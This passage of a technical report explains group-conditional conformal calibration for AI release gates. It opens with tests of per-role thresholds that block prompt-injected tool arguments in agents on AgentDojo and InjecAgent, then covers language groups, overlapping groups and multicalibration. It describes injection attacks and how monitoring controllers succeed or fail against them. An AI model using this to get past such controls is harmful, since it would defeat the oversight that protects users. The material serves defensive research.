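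The groups here are roles, and the rates are shares of arguments, not of requests. The loss is 1 if untrusted text has changed an argument against the user's intent and the controller lets that argument through. The score measures how much more an argument resembles the untrusted text than the user's prompt. Rahman and colleagues recorded six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, under attack on two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. They then replayed the recordings with different thresholds over 20 random splits into calibration and test data.

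Targets made up about 12% of arguments, so by the dilution bound a 1% average violation rate would allow violations in about 8% of targets. On AgentDojo, a controller with an average budget of 10% let through violations in 10.5% of GPT-4o's targets and in 0% to 8.7% of the other models'. Thresholds set per role let through none in the same test, but the comparison is uneven because their budget was 1%. The InjecAgent result is stronger evidence. With GPT-4o-mini, the average violation rate was only 2.9%, within the 10% budget, yet every attacked target got through.

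Reweighting the single loss to emphasise rare or risky roles did not solve the problem. Each of the four versions tested either exceeded the 1% limit for targets, with rates as high as 21.2%, or cut the share of tasks one model completed to 0.4%.

Role thresholds were safer, but less work got done with them. The next table averages over the six models. All the controls except the two conformal ones are simplified imitations of published defences. The last column gives the share of harmless arguments that each control blocked or changed.

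| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if flagged values are restored | Harmless arguments affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Blocking whole calls | 1.0% | 22.0% | 27.2% | 44.8% |
| One fixed threshold | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal, on the average | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Conformal, per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

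When the controller rejects flagged calls, agents complete less than half as many tasks with role thresholds as with whole-call blocking. Whole-call blocking also stops nearly as many attacks. Restoring the value from a trusted source, instead of rejecting the call, narrows the gap in completed tasks to two points. Rahman and colleagues did not rerun the agents after an intervention, so a live agent that could replan might do better or worse.

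Attacks also affected 85% to 94% of targets here, far more than they would in ordinary use. The dilution bound applies to attacks too. If attackers tampered with only 1% of targets, a 1% budget across all targets would allow every attack to succeed. Calibrating only on attacked arguments avoids this because it bounds the success rate among attacks, however rare they are.

The credential role was too rare to calibrate separately, with 0 to 22 calibration examples per split. Rahman and colleagues pooled it with targets and commands, which gave enough data for a 1% guarantee on the pool. But that guarantee limits only the average rate across the pool. If credentials were 5% of the pool, it could still hold with 20% of them going wrong, provided nothing else did. No credentials went wrong in the test, so Rahman and colleagues call the role empirically controlled, not individually certified.

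A certificate can also seem better supported than it is if the examples are related. When one run of an agent contributes several targets, their errors may be correlated, so 100 such targets can provide less information than targets from 100 separate runs. The same would be true if a chat assistant's calibration sample included many messages from one conversation. Rahman and colleagues suggest counting one argument per role from each run.

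### Frozen and recalibrated thresholds

Rahman and colleagues use the word "certificate" only when the calibration and test arguments are exchangeable, or when they have recalibrated on labelled data from new conditions. When they apply old thresholds to new conditions, they report only observed compliance, the share of tests in which the measured rate stayed within budget.

The tests covered eight changes of model or attack type, with a 2% budget for targets. The recalibrated rows use thresholds set on labelled data from the new conditions.

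| Thresholds | Control | Tests within budget | Worst violation rate, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Conformal, on the average | 57.5% | 5.2% |
| Frozen | Ordinary, per role | 100% | 0.0% |
| Frozen | Conformal, per role | 100% | 0.0% |
| Recalibrated | Ordinary, per role | 89.4% | 2.9% |
| Recalibrated | Conformal, per role | 97.5% | 0.8% |

Ordinary and conformal role thresholds did equally well when frozen, so the advantage over the average came from separating the roles, not from the conformal correction. After recalibration, the correction raised compliance by about eight points. Compliance was higher before recalibration than after. The frozen thresholds let through no violations, so they were probably stricter than the budget required, and recalibrating loosened them.

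In a further test, Rahman and colleagues calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four sets of tools and tested on the fourth. The frozen conformal role thresholds stayed within a 2% budget in all 24 combinations of model and tool set, with a worst violation rate of 1.5%, but they interfered with 42.2% of harmless arguments. The average controller stayed within the budget in 12 combinations, and the ordinary role thresholds did in 19. These results are encouraging for these benchmarks, but no theorem guarantees similar results on a new set of tools. On attacks that the score detected poorly, a single frozen threshold had violation rates of up to 60%. Recalibrated role thresholds kept the average violation rate at or below 0.06%, but interfered with as many as 84% of harmless arguments to do so.

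### Thresholds that failed in other languages

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 measured the effect of using one threshold for many languages. Both looked at wrong answers rather than harmful ones, but the gate works the same way. It acts on confident answers and passes the rest to a person.

In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Vangala (2026) trained one classifier to sort news articles in 16 African languages and another to judge the sentiment of tweets in 12. For each input, a conformal threshold produces a set of plausible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The system acts if the set has exactly one label. They repeated the calibration over 30 random splits.

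With one threshold calibrated on all languages together, the prediction sets contained the right label for 90.2% of news articles overall, but for only 77.5% in Somali, 83.7% in Tigrinya and 86.8% in Swahili. In Nigerian Pidgin, they contained it for 96.4%. Calibrating a separate threshold for each language brought the rate to between 89.1% and 91.0% in every language.

| News articles passed to a person | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
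|---|---|---|
| All languages | 6.6% | 10.1% |
| Somali | 9.5% | 42.9% |

With separate thresholds, 26.4% of Tigrinya articles and 16.5% of Swahili articles also went to a person. The overall share of tweets sent to a person fell only from 59.4% to 58.4%, but the share for individual languages ranged from 34.6% in Igbo to 85.1% in Xitsonga.

The Somali figures show that some of this extra human review came from the choice of loss. Under the shared threshold, the system labelled 90.5% of Somali articles itself and was right on 79.5% of those, so about 18.6% of all Somali articles got a wrong automatic label. The separate threshold cut that to about 3.2%, far below the 10% that the guarantee allows. The method guarantees that the set contains the right label, which is more than the operator needs. Applying the counting rule directly to wrong automatic labels would probably have sent fewer Somali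 articles to a person.

The shared threshold did worst on tweets in Oromo and Tigrinya, which were missing from that classifier's training data. The system labelled 9.3% of the Oromo tweets and 16.8% of the Tigrinya tweets on its own. About a third of those labels were right, no better than guessing among three options. Fitting a separate threshold to each language can't make the classifier better at that language, but it sent at least 95% of the tweets to a person.

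Vangala and Vangala conclude that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language are enough. That seems reasonable for a 10% target, since coverage varied between splits by only two or three percentage points, but the same spread would be larger than a 1% target itself. The examples must also resemble the traffic. When they calibrated on the tweet dataset's official development set and tested on its official test set, coverage in Moroccan Arabic was only 79.8%, even with a separate threshold for that language, compared with 90% on random splits of the same data.

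Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested Jev 1.13, a model that chooses among options supplied by a developer and gives a probability for each. The model had to pick the intent of a request to a voice assistant from five options. Brom used 1,000 English requests to set a threshold meant to guarantee that at least 95% of the answers the model acted on would be right. Brom then tested that threshold on another 1,000 translated requests for each of 51 other languages and regional variants.

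The guarantee held in 8 of the 51 languages: French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Swedish and Vietnamese. In the other 43, between 31% and 100% of simulated calibration samples led to a threshold that didn't meet it. In English, accuracy among accepted answers was 96.2%, which left a margin of 1.2 points. The guarantee held wherever accuracy was at most 1.1 points lower than in English and failed wherever it was at least 1.2 points lower, as in Swahili, where the gap was 8.8 points.

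Jev's probabilities were well calibrated on average in every language, with a mean error of no more than three points. That was not enough, because the English threshold accepted more than 99% of English answers. In a harder language, more answers have a low probability of being right, and a threshold that permissive presumably accepts most of them.

Brom could test recalibration only on Laya, an open-weight model that, without further training, is less accurate than Jev. With 1,000 calibration examples in each language and Kotte's strictest-first search, the promise held in 35 of 51 languages, but the model typically acted on only 45 requests in 1,000. A version fine-tuned on Portuguese acted on 752, but the promise held in only 20 languages. These counts probably understate how well recalibration works, because Brom judged each language on one fixed set of 1,000 requests, of which the gate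 sometimes accepted very few. When Brom used the same search but drew the calibration and test examples from the same pool, the promise held in all 190 evaluations.

A system can meet the same error target in every language and still handle far fewer requests automatically in some languages than in others. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, compared three vendors' models on 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages. They fitted a separate confidence threshold to each language for a 5% error rate among accepted answers. The share of requests handled automatically was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages. Machine-translating requests into English beforehand reduced the gap to between 7 and 14 points, though for one model the improvement in the other languages was within the margin of error.

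A release gate with separate thresholds would have the same effect on refusals. If 9% of Swahili drafts are harmful, as in the earlier example, the gate must hold back at least 8% of Swahili requests to reach a 1% rate of harmful outputs, compared with about 2% in other languages.

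## Groups that overlap

A medical question in Swahili belongs to two groups, so calibrating each group separately gives it two thresholds. For the invented assistant, the counting rule lets through one harmful draft among the 200 Swahili calibration examples and nine among the 1,000 medical ones. Suppose this puts the Swahili threshold at 0.25 and the medical threshold at 0.30. A Swahili medical draft with a risk score of 0.28 then passes the medical test but fails the Swahili one. At least four methods can settle such cases, and they differ mainly in how many harmless answers they hold back.

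### Splitting the groups into cells

The operator can remove the overlap by calibrating every combination of groups on its own. Two groups divide the traffic into four cells.

| Cell | Calibration examples | Harmful releases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili and medical | 20 | No threshold qualifies |
| Swahili, not medical | 180 | 0 |
| Medical, other languages | 980 | 8 |
| Neither | 8,820 | 87 |

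Each original group keeps its guarantee, because its rate is a weighted average of the rates in its cells. But the gate refuses more in small cells. The cell for medical questions in Swahili has only 20 examples. Even with no harmful release among them, the counting rule gives 1/21, or 4.8%, so the gate refuses every question in that cell. Swahili speakers who ask about other things also get slightly more refusals, because no harmful draft is allowed through in their cell.

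If m groups can overlap freely, they form up to 2ᵐ cells. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 cells, so the 10,000 calibration examples average fewer than ten per cell. Aldirawi and Guo had too few examples for grade 3 when they calibrated each severity grade of their retinal images separately. That grade had about 24 examples on average, and the method fell back on its most cautious setting for it in all 100 random splits.

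### The strictest threshold

The method in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) calibrates each group on all its examples, including those it shares with other groups. When a case belongs to several groups, the method applies the most cautious of their results. A gate that follows this rule releases a draft only if the draft's score is below the threshold of every group the request belongs to, so it would block the draft that scored 0.28.

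The bound for each group still holds. For example, the Swahili threshold keeps the chance of harm for the next Swahili request at or below α. The gate applies either that threshold or a lower one to each Swahili request. A lower threshold never releases a draft that a higher one would block, so the chance of harm stays at or below α. The same argument works for medical requests and any other group on the list, however the groups overlap. Aldirawi and Guo prove it for general losses that move in only one direction as the threshold changes.

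When groups overlap, the overall rate of harm can exceed a limit that every group meets, even if every request belongs to some group. Suppose two groups each contain 75% of all requests, with 50% in both, and no shared request ends in harm. If each group has a harm rate of 1%, its harmful requests make up 0.75% of all requests. The two groups have no harmful requests in common, so the overall rate is 1.5%. An operator who also wants to limit the overall rate should therefore include "all requests" as a group.

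The rule refuses more than the targets require. In the earlier example, a single threshold gives a rate of 6% in Swahili and 0.9% in other languages, or 1% overall. Adding a Swahili threshold lowers the Swahili rate to 1% and the overall rate to 0.9%. The gate could now release more in other languages and still meet every target. But the threshold for all requests still applies to those languages, and the operator computed it when the Swahili harm was still in the total. As a result, the gate releases about 900 harmful outputs a day when the target allows 1,000, and it holds back harmless answers that it could have released. Adding more groups can only lower thresholds further.

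In *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on simulated data. Ten yes-or-no features defined 20 groups, so every case belonged to ten of them, and some groups had noisier outcomes than others. Prediction intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. With 15,000 calibration examples, the strictest-threshold rule produced intervals that contained it well over 90% of the time in nearly all groups, most of all in the less noisy ones. When they predicted incomes from Californian census data, with groups defined by race and sex, the rule also exceeded the target in some groups, and its intervals were generally much wider than those of the other methods.

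When data are scarce, the strictest-threshold rule is still less conservative than splitting the data into cells. In a simulation with 100 calibration examples, three yes-or-no labels and a 10% error target, Aldirawi and Guo found that the error rate in a rare group was 12.1% with a single threshold, 6.2% with the strictest-threshold rule and 0.5% with cells. On average, the prediction sets contained 4.59 of the eight possible label combinations with the strictest-threshold rule and 6.30 with cells.

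### Turning coverage into harm

Most research on overlapping groups is about coverage, the share of cases in which a prediction set contains the right answer. Its methods can be applied to a release gate by giving each calibration example a number T. T is the draft's risk score if the draft is harmful, and a value above any sensible threshold, such as 2, if it is harmless. The gate then releases a harmful draft exactly when the threshold exceeds T, so a method that keeps the threshold at or below T for 99% of a group's requests keeps the group's harmful-output rate at or below 1%.

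Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, use the same technique to filter the claims in an answer. They score each answer by the lowest cutoff at which the loss from the remaining claims is acceptably low. The method works with any loss that never increases as the filter tightens, and they suggest a measure of toxic or discriminatory content as one possibility.

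### A threshold made of group terms

Instead of choosing between two thresholds, the operator can fit one formula that serves both groups:

λ(x) = β₀ + β₁ × [x is in Swahili] + β₂ × [x is medical].

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. With the invented values β₀ = 0.40, β₁ = −0.15 and β₂ = −0.10, the threshold would be 0.40 for non-medical questions in English, 0.25 for non-medical questions in Swahili, 0.30 for medical questions in English and 0.15 for medical questions in Swahili. The last threshold draws on all 1,180 examples in either group, not only the 20 in both.

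Jung and colleagues choose the terms by quantile regression, which minimises the pinball loss. For the gate, the loss on one example is

α × (T − λ) if λ ≤ T, and (1 − α) × (λ − T) if λ > T.

The two slopes are what make the method work. Imagine raising β₁ by a tiny amount ε. This raises the threshold for every Swahili request and for no other. Each Swahili example with a threshold above T now costs (1 − α)ε more, and each of the others costs αε less. At the minimum these changes cancel. If H of the n_G examples in the group have a threshold above T, then

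(1 − α) × H = α × (n_G − H), so H = α × n_G.

With 200 Swahili examples and a 1% target, H is 2, and both sides equal 1.98. The same calculation gives 1% among medical requests with β₂ and 1% overall with β₀. One fit meets all three targets because each group has a term that moves only its own members' thresholds.

The equality often cannot hold for harm. If only one of the 200 Swahili drafts is harmful, releasing everything gives a rate of 0.5%, and no threshold can raise it to 1%. The fit keeps raising β₁ until the threshold reaches the artificial score of 2, where it ties with the harmless drafts. Jung and colleagues assume continuous scores, which rules out such ties, and note that adding a little random noise to the scores satisfies the assumption. With noise, the threshold settles among the harmless drafts and H reaches 2, but one of the two drafts counted is harmless, so the real rate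 is still 0.5%.

An operator concerned with safety needs only the upper bound on the harm rate, which holds even with ties. At the minimum, lowering β₁ can't reduce the total loss either. Tied examples count among those whose loss would rise, so (1 − α) × H ≤ α × (n_G − H), and H is at most α × n_G. A rate below 1% is a fault only when the gate refuses harmless answers for no benefit, not when the group has too few harmful outputs to reach 1%.

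### Adding the new request to the fit

These equations describe only the calibration sample. The chance of harm on the next request may be slightly higher, for the same reason that the counting rule adds 1. If a plain fit on Swahili alone lets through two harmful drafts in 200, the chance that the next Swahili request ends in harm can be as high as 3/201, or about 1.5%.

Jung and colleagues bound this error with high probability over the draw of the calibration sample. Gibbs and colleagues restate the bound as being of the order of

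((log(1/δ) + d log n) / (n × p²))^(1/4),

where d is the number of groups, p is the group's share of requests and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With three groups, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, this comes to about 24 percentage points even for the average over all requests, leaving out an unspecified constant. The method may do far better than that in practice, but such a bound can't support a 1% target.

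Gibbs and colleagues remove the error by including the new request in the regression. For the release gate, their method has three steps.

1. Suppose that the new draft is harmful, so that its T is its own risk score.
2. Add it to the calibration sample and refit the group terms on all n + 1 examples.
3. Release the draft only if its score is below the refitted threshold.

If the draft is harmful, as supposed, the operator has fitted the terms to n + 1 correctly labelled examples. At most a share α of the group's examples then have a threshold above T. By exchangeability, the new request is equally likely to be any of the group's examples, so the chance that its threshold is above T is at most α. If the draft is harmless, releasing it does no harm. If "all requests" is the only group, the method reduces to the counting rule.

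This bound holds whether or not the scores are continuous, and it has no error term. If the scores are continuous, Gibbs and colleagues also show that a group's rate can fall at most d / ((n + 1) × p) below its target. With three groups and plentiful harmful drafts, the overall rate would lie between 0.97% and 1%, and the medical rate between 0.7% and 1%. For Swahili the limit is 1.5 percentage points, more than the target, so it gives no assurance against needless refusals.

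In their simulations, plain quantile regression fell noticeably short of the 90% coverage target when there was one group term for every 10 or 20 calibration examples, while the augmented version stayed close to it. The augmented version has to be refitted for each request, but most of the computation is in the first fit, and each later update takes little.

These guarantees do not extend to the intersection of two groups. Medical questions are a tenth of Swahili requests, so by the dilution bound their harmful-output rate could reach 10% while the rate for Swahili as a whole stayed at 1%. The operator could add Swahili medical questions to the list as a group with its own term. But 1% of 21 examples is 0.21, which is less than one, so the new draft can never fall below the threshold and the gate would block every medical question in Swahili, as it did with separate cells. A randomised version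 of the method hits the target exactly by deciding borderline cases at random, which for a group this small means choosing at random which answers to release.

### Calibrating the deployed rule

The strictest-threshold rule leaves part of its allowance unused because the operator calibrates each group separately and then combines the results. In November 2026 Aldirawi and Guo proposed calibrating the combined rule directly. To apply this to the gate, the operator starts with an offset h(x), such as a sum of group terms fitted on one half of the data. The gate releases a draft if s < h(x) + t, where t is a correction. The operator applies the counting rule to the other half of the data to find the largest t allowed for each group, then uses the smallest of these for everyone.

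The guarantee holds in every group at every sample size, however badly the offset fits. The proof is the same as for the strictest threshold, with corrections in place of thresholds. A poor offset causes more refusals but does not raise the bound on harm.

Aldirawi and Guo considered problems in which the separately calibrated pieces interact. In one simulation, the true answer is a combination of three yes-or-no labels, and the loss is the number of labels on which it differs from the nearest combination in the prediction set. They defined the groups by the true labels, so a candidate answer can be assigned to a group before anyone knows whether the case itself belongs to it. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also covers groups defined this way.

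Joining the sets calibrated for each group adds candidates that lower the loss more than necessary. With 25,600 examples and a permitted loss of 0.5, the joined sets had a worst-group loss of 0.362. Direct calibration had a loss of 0.497 and made the sets 17% smaller, or 27% smaller with a fitted offset.

Direct calibration lost its advantage when features known in advance defined the groups. Without an offset, it produced sets with an average of 1.325 members, compared with 1.321 for the union of per-group sets. Fitting an offset raised the average to 1.688 because there was no slack to recover. On the retinal images, where severe disease needed a much more cautious threshold than healthy eyes, direct calibration without an offset produced sets 8.4% larger than the union's.

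A release gate resembles these last two cases. Its groups must be identifiable before the judge labels anything, and their thresholds may differ a lot. Without an offset, direct calibration would apply the lowest group threshold to everyone, which in the running example could mean using the Swahili threshold for English. A good offset would avoid this, but fitting it uses up data, and half the sample contains only 100 Swahili examples.

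Having too few examples in one group is also a bigger problem here. If the operator lists medical questions in Swahili as a group, no correction qualifies for it, and because all groups share the smallest correction, the gate refuses all 100,000 requests a day. The strictest-threshold rule would refuse only the 200 in that group. Aldirawi and Guo found a similar effect with the retinal images when they kept only a quarter of the calibration data for the correction. The severe group had too few examples in 98% of splits, and direct calibration returned an average of 4.99 of the five grades, compared with 3.77 for the union.

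In a compromise from the same paper, the operator fits an offset on part of the data, finds a separate correction for each group on the rest, and applies the strictest correction among the groups that a request belongs to. The bound still holds in every group, and a group without enough data shuts out only its own members. If the offset fits well, the corrections will be nearly equal, so applying the strictest one loses little. With small samples, though, the loss from splitting the data can outweigh the gain from the offset. In the three-label simulation with 100 examples, this version's sets had about 6.0 members, compared with 4.59 without an offset. For a gate with a few hundred examples in its smaller groups, the plain strictest-threshold rule or the augmented regression seems safer.

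### Multivalid coverage

A group guarantee has a loophole, because an operator can meet it without a risk score or any skill at telling harmful drafts from harmless ones. Suppose 3% of drafts are harmful in every group. If the operator picked one day in three at random, released everything on those days and refused everything on the others, the harmful-output rate would be 1% in every group. If 9% of drafts were harmful in one group, releasing everything on one day in nine would be enough.

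Multivalid coverage closes the loophole by also conditioning on the threshold. For the release gate, the upper side of the condition is

For every listed group G and every value v that the threshold takes, the next request has probability at most α of ending in a released harmful output, given that it belongs to G and its threshold is v.

On the open days, the threshold lets every request through, and 3% of them end in harm. Averaging in the closed days no longer hides this. Jung and colleagues, who require equality and not just an upper limit, give the same reason for the definition: it excludes methods that reach their target by randomly mixing full and empty prediction sets. For an operator, this means that requests the gate treats leniently must be as safe, on average, as those it treats strictly.

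*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) expresses multivalid coverage as an ordinary group guarantee over a longer list, in which every group appears once for each possible threshold. Four groups and 100 possible thresholds make 400 entries. The regression requires the operator to specify in advance which requests belong to each entry, but the operator can't do this because each request's threshold depends on the fit.

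Jung and colleagues therefore repair a fitted rule step by step. Their algorithm looks for the pair of group and threshold with the largest error, weighted by the pair's size, shifts the threshold for those requests, and repeats until no large error remains. Each shift lowers the total pinball loss by a minimum amount, so the process must stop. (A related algorithm, which *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) introduced, works on a sequence of requests with no assumption about their source.)

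The repaired rule's guarantee is approximate, and it is looser for rare pairs. If the remaining error has size ε, the rate for a pair that makes up a share q of requests can differ from its target by up to √(ε/q). With ε at one in a million, this limit is about 0.3 percentage points for a pair that covers 10% of requests and about 2.2 points, more than twice a 1% target, for one that covers 0.2%.

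In the 20-group simulation, the algorithm stopped after about 46 rounds on average. Coverage in some groups differed from 90% by as much as one percentage point, whereas the plain sum of group terms gave almost exactly 90%. On the Californian census data, the algorithm stopped after about 11 rounds and had lower errors at individual thresholds than the group terms did. A one-point error hardly matters when the permitted error rate is 10%, but it could double a rate that is supposed to stay at 1%.

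### Every conceivable group

All these methods need a list of groups. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can usefully protect every set of requests above a certain size, including sets nobody thought of.

A crude way to protect every set that makes up at least a share δ of requests is to lower the overall target from α to αδ, as for a single group. The theorem shows that no method does essentially better. Suppose a method protects every such set, and no single input has a positive probability of recurring. Then its prediction intervals are on average at least as long as the shortest intervals that would meet the αδ target if the distribution were known.

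The same reasoning applies to the gate. Suppose the overall harmful-output rate R is above αδ and the verdict on each possible request is fixed. If the requests that end in harm are combined with enough harmless ones to make up a share δ of the traffic, the harm rate in that set is R/δ, which is above α. If verdicts instead vary at random, there may be no such set. But when no request ever appears twice, the operator can't tell from the calibration sample which case holds, so a method that protects every set in both cases must keep R at or below αδ.

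A gate that releases 1% of requests at random and refuses the rest is only technically an exception. It keeps the chance of harm at or below 1% for each request, and so for every set of requests. Barber and colleagues allow for such randomised rules in their theorem, but call the extreme case meaningless because it provides no information about the data.

Much more is possible when the list of groups is chosen in advance. The strictest-threshold rule is valid for any family of groups. Barber and colleagues also show that its intervals are nearly as short as the same rule would give with full knowledge of the distribution, provided that the family isn't too rich for the sample. They measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way, and it has to be small compared with δn/log²(n). A finite list of m groups has a VC dimension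 of at most log₂(m), so even a thousand groups have a VC dimension of at most nine. If the groups can instead divide up almost any 2n + 2 points in every possible way, only the crude approach is left.

For groups the size of Swahili in the running example, δn/log²(n) is about 2.4, so the theorem gives little information about how many needless refusals to expect at this sample size. The bound on harm still holds. The operator must fix the list of groups before looking at the calibration labels. An operator who searches those labels for clusters of harmful drafts and makes each cluster a group needs fresh data to calibrate those groups.

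### Tests on factual accuracy

Two sets of experiments have applied group guarantees to the answers of language models. Both concern false claims, which differ from harmful output because accurate instructions for a weapon are harmful and a wrong birth date usually isn't. Still, they show how much text a group guarantee can remove from answers.

Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o split each biography into separate claims, and a model checked the claims against passages from Wikipedia. A filter then removed claims whose confidence score was below a cutoff, with the target of leaving at most three false claims in 90% of biographies. Cherian and colleagues grouped people by how often their pages were viewed in January 2023. They used 5,890 biographies for calibration and 2,500 for testing, over 200 trials.

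With a single cutoff, the error rate varied with the popularity of the page, and the filter did worst on obscure people. The augmented regression brought every group's error rate close to the target, including that of the least-viewed pages, which were only 1.5% of the data. It kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones, so the biographies of obscure people were equally reliable but contained less information.

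The losses were heavier on medical questions, where the target was for 90% of answers to contain no unsupported claims. Filtering with a standard confidence score kept 24% of the claims on average, and filtering with a combination of four scores, tuned for the purpose, kept 39%. Cherian and colleagues also let the target vary from question to question so that most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. The stated probability that an answer was free of errors then ranged from 50% to 85%. Stating a lower probability is honest and may suit someone who can check the facts, but a limit on harm gives little protection if it is relaxed whenever it would remove too much text.

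In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the target fixed and improved the scores. They averaged the judgements of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3, with weights chosen to let through few false claims. They calibrated a separate threshold for each non-overlapping group. The table shows the results on medical questions with an 80% target, grouped by how likely the answer was to contain false claims.

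| Answers with no false claims left | One threshold | Cherian and colleagues | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk answers | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| Medium-risk answers | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| High-risk answers | 73% | 78% | 80% |
| Share of claims kept, all answers | 6% | 56% | 71% |

The single threshold missed its target by seven points in the group that most needed protection. The regression of Cherian and colleagues missed by two points, which doesn't contradict its theorem because the theorem covers only groups that have a term in the formula. Noh and colleagues say that simple linear features capture these risk groups poorly. They calibrated their own method directly on the groups, so the comparison favours it.

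Results on a third dataset, of questions written by experts, are harder to interpret. With a 95% target, the single threshold left 91% of answers free of false claims and the regression left 85%, averaged over 30 trials. A correctly applied conformal method would not fall that far short overall on exchangeable data, so the two baselines probably did not meet the conditions of their theorems.

The share of claims kept depends at least as much on the scores as on the calibration. Noh and colleagues' scores came from three large models, whereas the regression used scores from repeated sampling. Even so, the share their method kept on medical questions fell from 71% to 50% when the target rose from 80% to 90%, and to 30% at 95%. A 99% target, which corresponds to the 1% limit on harm in the running example, would presumably keep even less, although far fewer answers are harmful than contain a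 false claim.

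## Harm scores that are calibrated in every group

The gates described so far use the risk score only to rank drafts. If every score were halved, the counting rule would halve the threshold too and release the same drafts. Another approach is to convert the score into a probability of harm that is accurate in every listed group, then release only drafts with a low probability. One threshold could then apply to every group, and a medical question in Swahili would have a single score to compare with it, instead of separate medical and Swahili thresholds that may differ.

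### Calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

A risk score s is calibrated if, for every value v that it takes,

P(Y = 1, given s = v) = v.

If harm scores are calibrated, 3% of the drafts with a score of 3% are harmful. This can be true overall but false in particular groups. Suppose again that 3% of the invented assistant's drafts are harmful but 9% of its Swahili drafts are. If every draft gets a score of 3%, the scores are calibrated overall but too low for Swahili drafts.

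| Drafts | Number a day | Score | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 3% | 3% |
| Swahili | 2,000 | 3% | 9% |
| Other languages | 98,000 | 3% | 2.88% |

The score is calibrated, but it understates the risk in Swahili by a factor of three. Multiaccuracy rules this out. It requires the average score in each group to match the group's share of harmful drafts:

E[s, given G] = P(Y = 1, given G), for every G on the list.

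Errors within a group can still cancel out. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a group in which everyone has a 50% chance of some outcome. A predictor that assigns a probability of 0 to half the members and 1 to the other half is right on average but wrong about every member.

They therefore proposed multicalibration, which applies the calibration condition inside each group:

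P(Y = 1, given s = v and G) = v, for every G on the list and every value v.

If "all requests" is on the list, a multicalibrated score is also calibrated and multiaccurate. The reverse does not always hold. A second invented score, which takes only the values 2% and 12%, is calibrated and multiaccurate but not multicalibrated.

| Drafts | Harmful at a score of 2% | Harmful at a score of 12% | Average score | Share harmful |
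|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,800 of 90,000 (2%) | 1,200 of 10,000 (12%) | 3% | 3% |
| Swahili | 54 of 600 (9%) | 126 of 1,400 (9%) | 9% | 9% |
| Other languages | 1,746 of 89,400 (1.95%) | 1,074 of 8,600 (12.5%) | 2.88% | 2.88% |

This score is calibrated overall and has the right average in both groups. But it is uninformative in Swahili, where 9% of drafts are harmful at either value. A gate with a threshold of 5% would release the 90,000 drafts in the first column. Harmful drafts would make up 2% of those released overall and 9% of those released in Swahili.

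Multivalid coverage applies the same kind of condition to a threshold instead of a probability. Neither condition can hold exactly with a finite sample, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow a tolerance τ. Their definition can exclude up to a share τ of the group. In the rest of the group, the share of harmful drafts at each score must be within τ of that score.

### Correcting one group and one score at a time

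The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can start from any score. Applied to the gate, it has four steps.

1. Round the scores to a grid, such as whole percentages, so that many drafts share each value.
2. For every listed group and every value, compare the score with the share of harmful drafts in the labelled sample.
3. If a large enough set of drafts has a gap wider than the tolerance, add the gap to the score of every draft in that set.
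4. Repeat until no such gap remains.

In the second example, the algorithm raises the scores of 600 Swahili drafts from 2% to 9%, closing a gap of seven percentage points. It then lowers the other 1,400 Swahili scores from 12% to 9%. These corrections slightly disturb the overall calibration, because 1.95% of the drafts still scored at 2% are harmful, as are 12.5% of those still scored at 12%. The algorithm stops there if the tolerance is half a percentage point, but continues if it is tighter.

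It might seem that corrections in overlapping groups could undo one another for ever. They can't, because each one lowers the average squared error of the score. Take a set that makes up a share q of all drafts, in which every draft has the score v and a share r is harmful. Its average squared error is

E[(Y − v)²] = r(1 − r) + (r − v)².

Changing the score from v to r removes the last term, so the squared error over all drafts falls by q(r − v)². This error starts at most at 1 and can't go below zero.

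The size of each fall in squared error limits the number of corrections. Let γ be the smallest group's share of requests and w the spacing of the grid. The algorithm skips sets that hold less than a share τw of their group, so q is at least τwγ. The gap is at least τ, so each correction lowers the squared error by at least τ³wγ, and at most 1/(τ³wγ) corrections are possible. Rounding and sampling error change the constant. For multiaccuracy, the algorithm shifts whole groups, and the same argument gives a limit of 1/(τ²γ). With a tolerance and spacing of 1% and a smallest group of 2%, the first limit is five billion corrections and the second is 500,000. Actual runs should need far fewer, since most corrections will lower the error by more than the minimum.

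Multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, because its corrections only lower squared error, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out. But the gain in average accuracy can be tiny. The two Swahili corrections lower the squared error by 0.15%, from 0.02820 to 0.02816, even though they raise 600 scores from 2% to 9%.

The corrected gate now refuses every Swahili request, because all the scores are 9% and the threshold is still 5%. Calibration has removed a false assurance, but the score is no better at telling harmful Swahili drafts from harmless ones. Calibrating on a longer list of groups can sometimes make the score better at this. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a group in which half the members are certain to have the outcome and the other half are certain not to. A score of 50% for everyone is calibrated in that group. If the first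 half is also on the list, its members must score 100% and the rest 0%.

### From calibrated scores to released answers

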